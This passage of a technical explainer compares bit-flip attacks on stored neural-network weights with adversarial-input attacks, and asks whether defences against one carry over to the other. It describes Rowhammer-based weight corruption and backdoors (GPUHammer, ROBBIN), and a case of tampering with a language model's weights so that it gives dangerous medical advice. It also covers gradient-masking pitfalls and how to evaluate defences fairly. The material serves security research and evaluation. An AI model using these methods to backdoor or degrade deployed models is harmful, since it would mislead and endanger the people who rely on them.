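# Does protecting a neural network against bit flips also protect it against adversarial inputs?

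## Two ways to attack a trained network: its stored weights and its inputs

A trained neural network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the label "goose"). An attacker who wants the network to give the wrong label can change either the weights, which are stored in a computer's memory as bits (ones and zeros), or the photograph. A bit-flip attack changes chosen bits of the weights while the network is in use. It is one form of parameter tampering, which covers any deliberate change to a trained network's weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

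Researchers mostly study the two attacks separately and build separate defences for them. A defence against bit flips might also give some protection against adversarial examples, because in both attacks a tiny, well-chosen change does disproportionate damage, and attackers find that change with much the same mathematics. Few experiments have measured this directly, and their results do not all agree.

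### What each attacker can do

A claim that a network is "robust" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can change, how much they can change it, what they know, and what they want to achieve. The usual threat models for bit-flip attacks and adversarial inputs differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | Attack on the weights | Attack on the input |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A few stored bits of the network | The pixels of one image |
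| What goes wrong | Every later input, or every input of a chosen kind | The altered image only |
| Access | A way to disturb the machine's memory, and usually a copy of the weights | A way to submit an image, and for the strongest attacks a copy of the weights |
| Budget | Number of flipped bits | Largest change to any one pixel (epsilon) |

Researchers have studied adversarial examples far more than attacks on stored weights. The attacker calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The altered image can look unchanged to a person but still cause the network to mislabel it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in many small steps.

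Accuracy figures mean different things under the two kinds of attack. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, point out that their attack on the weights cannot push accuracy down to zero. The same damaged network has to handle every image, so the attacker can at best reduce it to random guessing, which is still right 10% of the time when there are ten classes. An input attack can reach 0% because it tailors its change to each image. With ten classes, 10% accuracy therefore means that a weight attack has fully succeeded, but that a network under an input attack is still slightly robust.

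### How a weight sits in memory

Training usually produces weights in floating-point format, a kind of scientific notation with separate bits for the exponent. To save memory and time, engineers often convert them to 8-bit integers, a step known as quantisation. In the scheme that Rakin and colleagues use, each layer of the network has its own quantisation step, the real-valued gap between neighbouring integer codes:

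Δw = (largest weight in the layer) / 127

The computer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, Δw, and stores only the integer that multiplies Δw. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, Δw is 0.005, and the computer stores a weight of 0.06 as 12, or 00001100 in binary.

Negative numbers need a convention, and nearly all computers use two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flip the top bit of 00001100 and the stored integer becomes 12 − 128 = −116. The weight is now −116 × 0.005 = −0.58, a change of 0.64. Flip the bottom bit instead and 12 becomes 13, which moves the weight by 0.005. The choice of bit within a weight therefore matters by a factor of 128. (A top-bit flip always moves a weight by 128 steps, one more than the layer's largest weight is worth. However small the weight was before, it ends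 up with a change bigger than anything training put in that layer.)

Still, quantisation limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, while floating point has no comparable limit. If the same weight of 0.06 is stored in 16-bit floating point, flipping the top bit of its exponent changes it to roughly 3,900. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight was enough to wreck a full-precision network, so they attacked 8-bit networks, where the attacker has to choose carefully which bits to flip.

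### Progressive bit search

The attacker chooses which bits to flip using a method called progressive bit search. It needs the weights, the ability to compute gradients through the network, and a small batch of sample images, but nothing from the training set.

1. Feed the batch through the intact network and record the outputs. These stand in for the correct labels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit, where the loss measures how far the network's outputs have moved from the recorded ones.
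3. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient. Flip it if the flip should raise the loss (a 0 with a positive gradient, or a 1 with a negative one), run the batch again, note the new loss, and put the bit back.
4. Compare the layers, and flip for good the one bit that did the most harm.
5. Return to step 2 with the damaged network, and carry on until accuracy has fallen far enough.

The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight multiplied by the bit's place value, so the top bit always ranks first within a weight. But a gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and flipping the top bit is a large one, so step 3 tries the flip and measures the loss directly.

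On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, flipping 13 of about 93 million bits reduced accuracy on ImageNet (a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object) from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced it by less than one percentage point. Larger networks were no safer; ResNet-50 needed 11 flips out of 204 million bits. All these figures are medians over five runs of a simulation in which software altered the weights, without any memory fault.

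Part of the explanation is that errors grow as they pass through the network. When Rakin and colleagues confined the attack to the first layer of another classifier, VGG16, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Twenty flips in the last layer left its accuracy at 84.6%.

*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack's bit-flipping rule as a variant of FGSM, a method for generating adversarial examples. Both methods use the sign of a gradient to increase the network's loss, but FGSM uses the gradient with respect to input pixels, while the bit-flip attack uses the gradient with respect to stored bits. A network with weak gradients of one kind does not necessarily have weak gradients of the other.

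### Attacks with a chosen outcome

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success, and the owner will probably notice that the network has started guessing at random. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) keeps the layer-by-layer search but changes the loss it optimises. One version sends every input to a single class. Another sends one class to another and ignores the rest. A stealthy version adds a term to the loss that penalises mistakes on all the other classes. With 27 bit flips, it made ResNet-18 classify every "hen" image as a "goose". Overall accuracy was 59.35%, about ten points below that of a clean ResNet-18, so the attack was only relatively stealthy.

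TA-LBF (targeted attack with limited bit flips) has an even narrower aim, to make the network mislabel one particular image. The attacker leaves that image unchanged and tries to preserve the network's behaviour on other images.

TBT (Targeted Bit Trojan) and ProFlip attack both the weights and the inputs. The attacker flips bits so that the network behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen label when an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Then the attacker adds the trigger to an input. Rakin and colleagues mention a bit-flip trojan of this type that needs close to a hundred flips and no retraining, but they exclude it from their own threat model, in which the attacker can't change the input. A trigger differs somewhat from an adversarial example, since the same pattern works on any image, and it works because the attacker has already changed the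 weights to respond to it. A network that resists ordinary adversarial examples could therefore still be fooled by a trigger, and testing a network with triggers is weak evidence of how well it resists ordinary adversarial examples.

### The missing budget

Papers on adversarial examples normally fix the attacker's budget and report how much accuracy remains. Papers on bit flips tend to let the attacker flip bits until the network does no better than guessing, then report the number of flips. Hector and colleagues object that this leaves out the attacker's budget, an odd omission for an attack that depends on physical faults, each of which takes effort and risks detection.

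They also show that the flip count is an unreliable measure. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting points and attacked each copy five times. Reducing VGG-11 to 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took between 43 and 113 flips on average, depending on the copy, but reducing it to 25% took only 13 to 20. Most of the flips, and most of the variation between copies, therefore came after the network was already useless. ResNet-20 took 7 to 27 flips on average to reach 11%, but only 2 to 4 to reach 75%. So a defence that raises the count from 20 to 50 may have no more effect than changing the random seed.

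One VGG-11 released by other researchers failed after just 10 bit flips. Hector and colleagues found that nearly all its weights were close to zero, but one in each layer had a magnitude of about 3. The largest weight sets the quantisation step, so each outlier increased the step for its whole layer, and flipping the top bit of any near-zero weight in that layer changed it by about 3.

The search can miss the most damaging bits to flip. In a small network with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected ones, the standard search made almost all its flips in the last layer. When confined to the first layer, the same search reduced accuracy to 20% with more than 50 fewer flips. A high flip count may therefore reflect either a strong network or a poor search. Hector and colleagues recommend using a fixed budget, or at least several intermediate accuracy goals, and attacking single layers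 as a cross-check.

### Flipping bits in real memory

The best-known way to flip bits like those 13 is Rowhammer, which targets DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer. DRAM holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row repeatedly at high speed, the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit flips when its cell loses enough charge before the next refresh. The attacker never writes to the victim's data and only needs to run a program on the same machine. Rakin and colleagues carried out their targeted attack this way on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, using a program without special privileges.

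Most networks of any size run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended Rowhammer to that memory in *GPUHammer*, producing eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. They tested the memory to find cells that flip. Then they allocated a large block, released the piece that held one of those cells, and let the victim's program load its weights there. They shifted the network by a random distance and tried again, up to 50 times, without searching for the most damaging bit, and reported the worst result. Two of the four cells they used lined up with the top exponent bit of 16-bit weights, and a single flip there cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. The other two lined up with low-order bits, and flipping those had almost no effect on accuracy.

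The conditions favoured the attacker because attacker and victim shared one GPU and error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, was off. The attack produced no exploitable flips in 32-bit weights, and no flips at all on two other cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The demonstration also used floating-point weights, where one lucky flip is enough, so it does not show that an attacker could flip 13 chosen bits in an 8-bit network.

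Two attacks from spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used GPU bit flips to take over the whole computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they work only when the machine's IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default; a third attack succeeded with it on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to hammer the target's neighbours much harder than the decoy rows used to divert the memory's built-in protection. With ECC off, their attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 for the 2025 attack.

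ECC had been NVIDIA's recommended defence. It corrects one flipped bit in a 16-byte word and detects two, but three can corrupt data undetected. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000 and gained administrator rights on the machine. Each uncorrectable error disables the card until it is reset. The research-computing consortium OSG (2026) warned its members that a driver update alone does not fully fix the fault and urged them to deal with shared GPUs first.

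Even at 377,000 flips per gigabyte, only about one bit in 23,000 is weak, so most of the bits an attacker would like to flip won't flip. In *ROBBIN*, Fei (2026) argues that earlier Rowhammer backdoor attacks did not account for this and failed unpredictably, because unplanned flips nearby spoiled both the trigger and the network's normal accuracy. ROBBIN first maps the weak cells of a given memory chip, then arranges the network's memory pages over them so that all the resulting flips, including the unwanted ones, together produce a working backdoor. In tests on three DDR4 chips and two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, close to 90% of images carrying the trigger got the attacker's label, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The tests covered only CPU memory chips and small networks, but a practical attacker is probably more like this one than one who can flip any 13 bits at will.

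Some attackers can rewrite as many weights as they like. The security firm Eclypsium changed a language model's weights through the auxiliary processors that manage data-centre servers, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The method takes under a minute, but it works only if the attacker has access to the management network and certain protections are off. NVIDIA replied that strong memory protections block it. A defence that raises the number of flips needed from 13 to 100 helps against Rowhammer, but not against someone with that kind of access or with the administrator rights that the 2026 GPU attacks provide.

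### Checking the weights or changing the model

Defences against bit flips check the weights, change the model, or do both. To check the weights, software keeps a checksum of each block, recomputes it while the network runs, and raises an alarm or restores a clean copy if the two differ. ECC does a similar job in hardware. Changes to the model make a flip less harmful or a damaging flip harder to find. Engineers can restrict the weights to two values, train the network with damaged weights, or, as the defence Aegis does, add early exits, which are extra output points partway through the network. Some proposals combine both approaches, such as the honeypot neurons that Lin and colleagues list among the options for GPUs. These are decoys built into the model to attract the attacker's search, so that the defender knows where to check.

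A checksum does not change the network's answer to any image, including adversarial ones. If protecting the weights also protects against adversarial inputs, that protection must come from defences that change the model.

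## How adversarial inputs are generated, and what a fair test needs

To test whether a bit-flip defence also protects against adversarial inputs, researchers alter a set of test images, feed them to the defended network and report its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly. This is only an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. A high robust accuracy can therefore mean a robust network or a weak attack. Weak attacks are common. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples soon turn out to be incorrect.

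### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε, the largest change allowed.

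Take a classifier that sees four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and chooses between "goose" and "hen" by a weighted sum:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5

A positive score means "goose". The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) shows a goose, and its score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier is correct. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient is (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80), and its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.1, adding ε times these signs to the image gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8). The score of this attacked image is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.4, which means "hen".

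No pixel changed by more than 0.1, but the score changed by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8 because every pixel change moved it in the same direction. For a linear classifier, no other change within the 0.1 limit does more harm. The effect grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so even if the average weight had a size of only 0.1, changing each number by 0.031 could move the score by about 9.5. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

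Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula in one region of input space and another in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many such regions, and tends to cross more than a path in a random direction. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear classifiers therefore rests on a rough approximation at best. The gradient at the original image can be a poor guide even a short distance away, which is a good reason to recompute it along the way.

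### Many small steps

PGD does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can rerun it from other starting points.

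Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training. At each training step they attacked the current network, then adjusted its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

minimise over weights θ: the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

On CIFAR-10 the resulting network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the budget were the same each time, so only the lowest figure is a useful measure of the network's robustness.

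Networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those images but had no robustness to PGD. A good FGSM score on its own is therefore very weak evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it.

### Few pixels, or the smallest change

FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel by a little. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, changes a few pixels by a lot. The attacker picks a target class t and computes how each class's output F responds to each pixel. A pixel i then gets the score

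Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the others, and zero if not. The attacker brightens the top-scoring pixels (usually a pair at a time), recomputes the scores and repeats until the label changes or the allowance of pixels runs out. Of all the input attacks, this one most resembles progressive bit search, since both rank single locations by gradient and have a budget that is a count. Carlini and colleagues still consider JSMA useful but say that it takes more care to apply correctly than a long run of gradient steps.

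The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and λ sets how heavily size counts. A common choice of L is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. (Logits are the network's raw class scores, before a function called softmax converts them into probabilities.) This L is positive exactly when the network gets the image wrong. The attacker tries different values of λ and keeps the smallest successful change.

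Attacks can measure the size of a change in three ways: the number of changed pixels (L0), the ordinary straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change to any pixel (L∞). If a test sets an L∞ limit, an attack that minimises straight-line distance may exceed it by concentrating the change on a few pixels, even though an attack designed for that limit would have succeeded. The reported accuracy is then too high.

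### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only query the network can estimate a gradient numerically. For pixel i the estimate is

[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ changes that pixel alone and h is a small number. The ZOO attack works this way. Square Attack estimates no gradient at all: it tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Both need the class scores. Boundary Attack needs only the label, and starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong, then moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

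In a transfer attack, the attacker generates adversarial images on a substitute network and submits them to the target. This is easy to run but can be extremely weak. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under direct attack. It kept 64.2% when the PGD images were generated on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when that copy was trained only on clean images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

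### Why a budget needs a pixel scale

The usual L∞ budgets, for pixels scaled between 0 and 1, are ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget can be much larger because nearly all its pixels are either black or white, and a person can still read the digit after a change of 0.3. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

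These numbers depend on the scale used for pixel values. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 because their pixel values run from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which was one grey level on the scale that network converted its pixels to, but would be nearly two grey levels on a 0–1 scale.

It is easy to apply the perturbation at the wrong scale. Many networks begin by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is around 0.25 for a typical set of photographs. If an experimenter applies ε = 0.031 after that division, the real change to the image is 0.031 × 0.25, or about 2/255. This is a quarter of the intended budget, so the network will look much more robust than it is.

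### Gradient masking

A defence can also defeat PGD through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

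Bit-flip defences are prone to gradient masking, which is sometimes deliberate. Progressive bit search uses gradients to rank bits, so distorting the gradients makes the damaging bits harder to find. This may provide real protection against an attacker who has no other way to search. But the same change can stop PGD from finding adversarial images that still exist.

Binary activations are a clear case. A network with them replaces each intermediate value by +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The graph of that function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, and the gradient that reaches the pixels is 0 too. FGSM then adds ε × 0 and returns the original image. An experimenter who doesn't notice will report a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy. (Binary weights alone do not cause this. The attacker differentiates with respect to the pixels,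 and the weights are just constants in that calculation. Trouble starts when the activations are binary as well, or when the network rounds them coarsely.)

Random exits cause a different problem. Some networks, such as those protected by Aegis, have several early exits and pick one at random for each input. The gradient from one run then applies only to the exit used on that run. The next run may use a different exit, so an attack that follows one gradient at a time keeps changing direction.

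Large logits can also cause masking. If the correct class's logit is far above the others, softmax gives that class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked this way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. On average they changed 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 out of 784.

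### Surrogate gradients, averaging and adaptive attacks

If a step in the network has no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute one. Athalye and colleagues call their method for this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the loss is the network's real loss, but in the backward pass replaces the step with a smooth function that resembles it. For a binary activation, the attacker might use a slope of 1 near zero.

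Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the defence had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. A version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained this version against their own weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

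For a network with random parts, the attacker averages the gradient over n runs:

∇ ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(fᵣ(x), y)

where fᵣ is the network with one random draw r. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Another defence in the study randomly switched off parts of each layer, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers of a third defence, which randomly resized and padded each image, had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues brought its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

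Neither technique is a guarantee. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences and circumvented all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used. Nearly all of the defences had been published with an adaptive test by their own designers.

EMPIR is the case closest to a bit-flip defence. It uses three networks that vote on the label. One has full precision, and the other two use 2-bit activations with 4-bit or 2-bit weights. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the much larger ε = 0.1, so low precision had mainly made the network harder to attack properly.

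Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so that tiny changes to the image change the loss abruptly. They claimed 50% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% with an attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image.

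Sometimes a defence looks robust only because the attack wasn't run for long enough. One ensemble defence had a reported accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy fell to 26% when the step size was tripled, to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. Repeated runs of a different attack reduced it to zero.

### AutoAttack and the current record

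Few researchers have time to design an adaptive attack for every network they compare, so most use AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) describe it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, check progress at set points, and halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from logits:

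DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated logits can't mask its gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image.

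A fair test needs a mix of attacks because a network can resist one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% under the DLR version. Across 49 networks without random parts, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. For networks with random parts, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step of the attack.

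*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date. But AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The two positions are compatible, since Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. For example, AutoAttack does not supply a surrogate gradient for a binary activation, so the experimenter has to provide one or rely on Square Attack alone.

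The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top CIFAR-10 entry is a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and one by Wang and colleagues is fifth. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists robust accuracy at 8/255 as 70.7% for Wang's network and 71.1% for one by Peng and colleagues. It omits the Bartoldson network, which should score higher than both because it ranks first on RobustBench. In the sample of more ordinary entries that *VanillaBench* (2026) covers, robust accuracy runs from 27% to 64%, and networks built for robustness have clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than ordinary networks of the same design.

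Nearly all the leading networks owe their robustness to adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. If a bit-flip defence without adversarial training appeared to reach 60% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a faulty test would be a more likely explanation than real robustness.

### Warning signs

Some results are close to impossible if the attack is working properly, and Athalye and colleagues list them as signs of gradient masking:

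- **FGSM does more damage than PGD.** Many steps should do at least as well as one, so PGD has probably got stuck.
- **An attack without gradients beats one with them.** Against a network by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy, while the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack left between 32% and 79%.
- **Random noise fools the network where PGD fails.**
- **Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows, or never reaches zero.** One defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and its designers took the shape of the curve as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues then cut its accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

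A test can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automatic check that caught 11 of 12 known cases of masking, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### A checklist for the experiments

Carlini and colleagues put bit flips outside the threat model for adversarial examples, and they hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the designers stated. So a bit-flip defence that fails under PGD may still do everything its designers promised. But anyone who claims carry-over is making a claim about inputs, and the evidence has to meet the standard for inputs:

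1. **Budget:** Does the paper state ε, the pixel scale and the measure of size?
2. **Strength:** Did the testers go beyond FGSM and transfer attacks, and run PGD until more steps and restarts made no difference?
3. **Gradients:** Did they use a surrogate for every binary or rounded step, and average over every random one?
4. **Cross-check:** Did they try at least one attack without gradients, and did it do worse than PGD?
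5. **Baseline:** Did they attack the same network without the defence, at the same budget, and report clean accuracy for both?
6. **Both attacks:** Did they test the same defended network against bit flips and adversarial inputs, or two differently trained versions?
7. **Chance:** Is the gain larger than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds?

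## Why protecting the weights may leave sensitivity to inputs unchanged

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its incoming values x by its weights w and adds up the results, usually with a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = w·x + b

The unit then applies an activation function to its sum s, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs s if s is positive and zero otherwise. An attacker who changes the incoming values x by δ shifts s by w·δ, and one who changes the weights w by Δ shifts s by Δ·x. The rest of the network receives only the unit's output, so equal shifts in s have the same effect on it whether they come from the incoming values or the weights.

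### The case for expecting carry-over

Write g for the rate at which the loss changes with s. For small changes, the loss then rises by roughly

- g · (w·δ) when the attacker changes the input, and
- g · (Δ·x) when the attacker changes the weights.

Both expressions contain g. If a defence makes g smaller, an error in this unit affects later layers less, so both attacks do less harm. For example, if an engineer trains a network to keep its answer when a flipped bit moves one of its sums by 0.2, an adversarial image that works by moving the same sum by 0.19 should also fail.

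The same holds for the network as a whole. To first order, an input attack changes the loss by ∇ₓL·δ and a weight attack changes it by ∇_θL·Δ, where θ stands for all the weights, and both gradients pass backwards through the same later layers. A flipped bit in the first layer also reaches the second layer as a changed input. Carry-over is therefore most plausible for defences that make the later layers damp errors, whatever caused them. (When both change at once, the sum also gains a cross term, Δ·δ, which matters for the joint bounds in a later section.)

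### Where the two shifts differ

The other factors in the two expressions have little to do with each other. Under a limit of ε per incoming value, the most an input attacker can shift the sum is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

A single flip of the top bit of weight i shifts it by

128 × quantisation step × |xᵢ|

Training that shrinks this unit's weights weakens input attacks, but it reduces the damage from a bit flip only if it also shrinks the largest weight in the layer, which sets the quantization step. Clipping the incoming values to a smaller range limits the damage from a flip, but an input attacker who stays inside that range can still use the full ε.

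The attackers also solve different problems:

- Input attack: the average over images of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- Weight attack: the maximum over Δ of [ average over images of L(θ + Δ, x, y) ]

An input attacker chooses a new δ for every image, while a weight attacker has to find one Δ that works for all of them. A single weight change can still affect many images in the same way, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Lowering a weight that multiplies one of these outputs lowers the sum for every image on which that output is above zero. A defender could make such attacks harder by having different images rely on different weights, so that no short list of flips would disrupt the results for all of them. This would not help against adversarial images, because an input attacker deals with one image at a time.

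The two attacks also work under different limits. An input attacker makes a tiny change to every pixel, while a bit-flip attacker makes a few large changes to the weights. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives the best small step under each kind of limit. If the change to each pixel is limited, the attacker should move every pixel along the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. If the total change is limited, the attacker should put all of it into the pixel with the largest gradient. Progressive bit search is much closer to the second case. The first-order formulas also predict its effects poorly, because flipping a weight's top bit is a large change.

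### Defences that leave the function alone

Some defences only check the stored weights and restore them if they have changed. As long as the weights are intact, the defended network gives the same output as the original for every image, including adversarial ones. We therefore know without an experiment that its robust accuracy is the same as the original's under any attack and any budget. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is also the same, so PGD finds the same adversarial images if it starts from the same points.

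An ordinary classifier has almost no robustness to adversarial inputs. Tramèr and Boneh's normally trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.7% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% of attacked ones at ε = 4/255, half the usual perturbation limit. With checksums added, its accuracy on the attacked images would still be 0.0%. If an experiment reported a gain from checksums, the likely cause would be a mistake or chance variation in the attack.

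The argument requires the two networks to agree on every image, a much stronger condition than equal accuracy on a test set. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network normally and another on L∞ attacks. The networks had similar accuracy on clean images, 99.4% and 99.1%, but under L∞ attacks with ε = 0.3, the normally trained network scored 0.0% and the other scored 91.4%.

It also assumes that the weights are intact. After a bit-flip attack, the network behaves like the original only if the repair was complete.

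### The same function with different fault tolerance

Two networks can also compute the same function but differ in how well they tolerate internal errors. Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Synaptic balancing* for recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if you multiply all the weights leading into a unit by 4 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 4, the unit's activity is four times as large, but the rest of the network receives the same signal from it as before.

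Stock and colleagues then added random noise to the activity of the hidden units. Two networks related by such a rescaling behaved differently with the noise, although their outputs had been identical without it. To find the most tolerant version, they gave each connection a score, its squared weight times the average squared slope of the sending unit's activation function. Noise does the least damage when the scores of the connections into each unit have the same total as the scores of those out of it. They point out that no rescaling can alter how the output responds to fluctuations in the input, because that depends only on the function the network computes.

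Their noise disturbs the units' activity, while a bit flip changes a stored weight. The made-up example below applies the same idea to bit flips.

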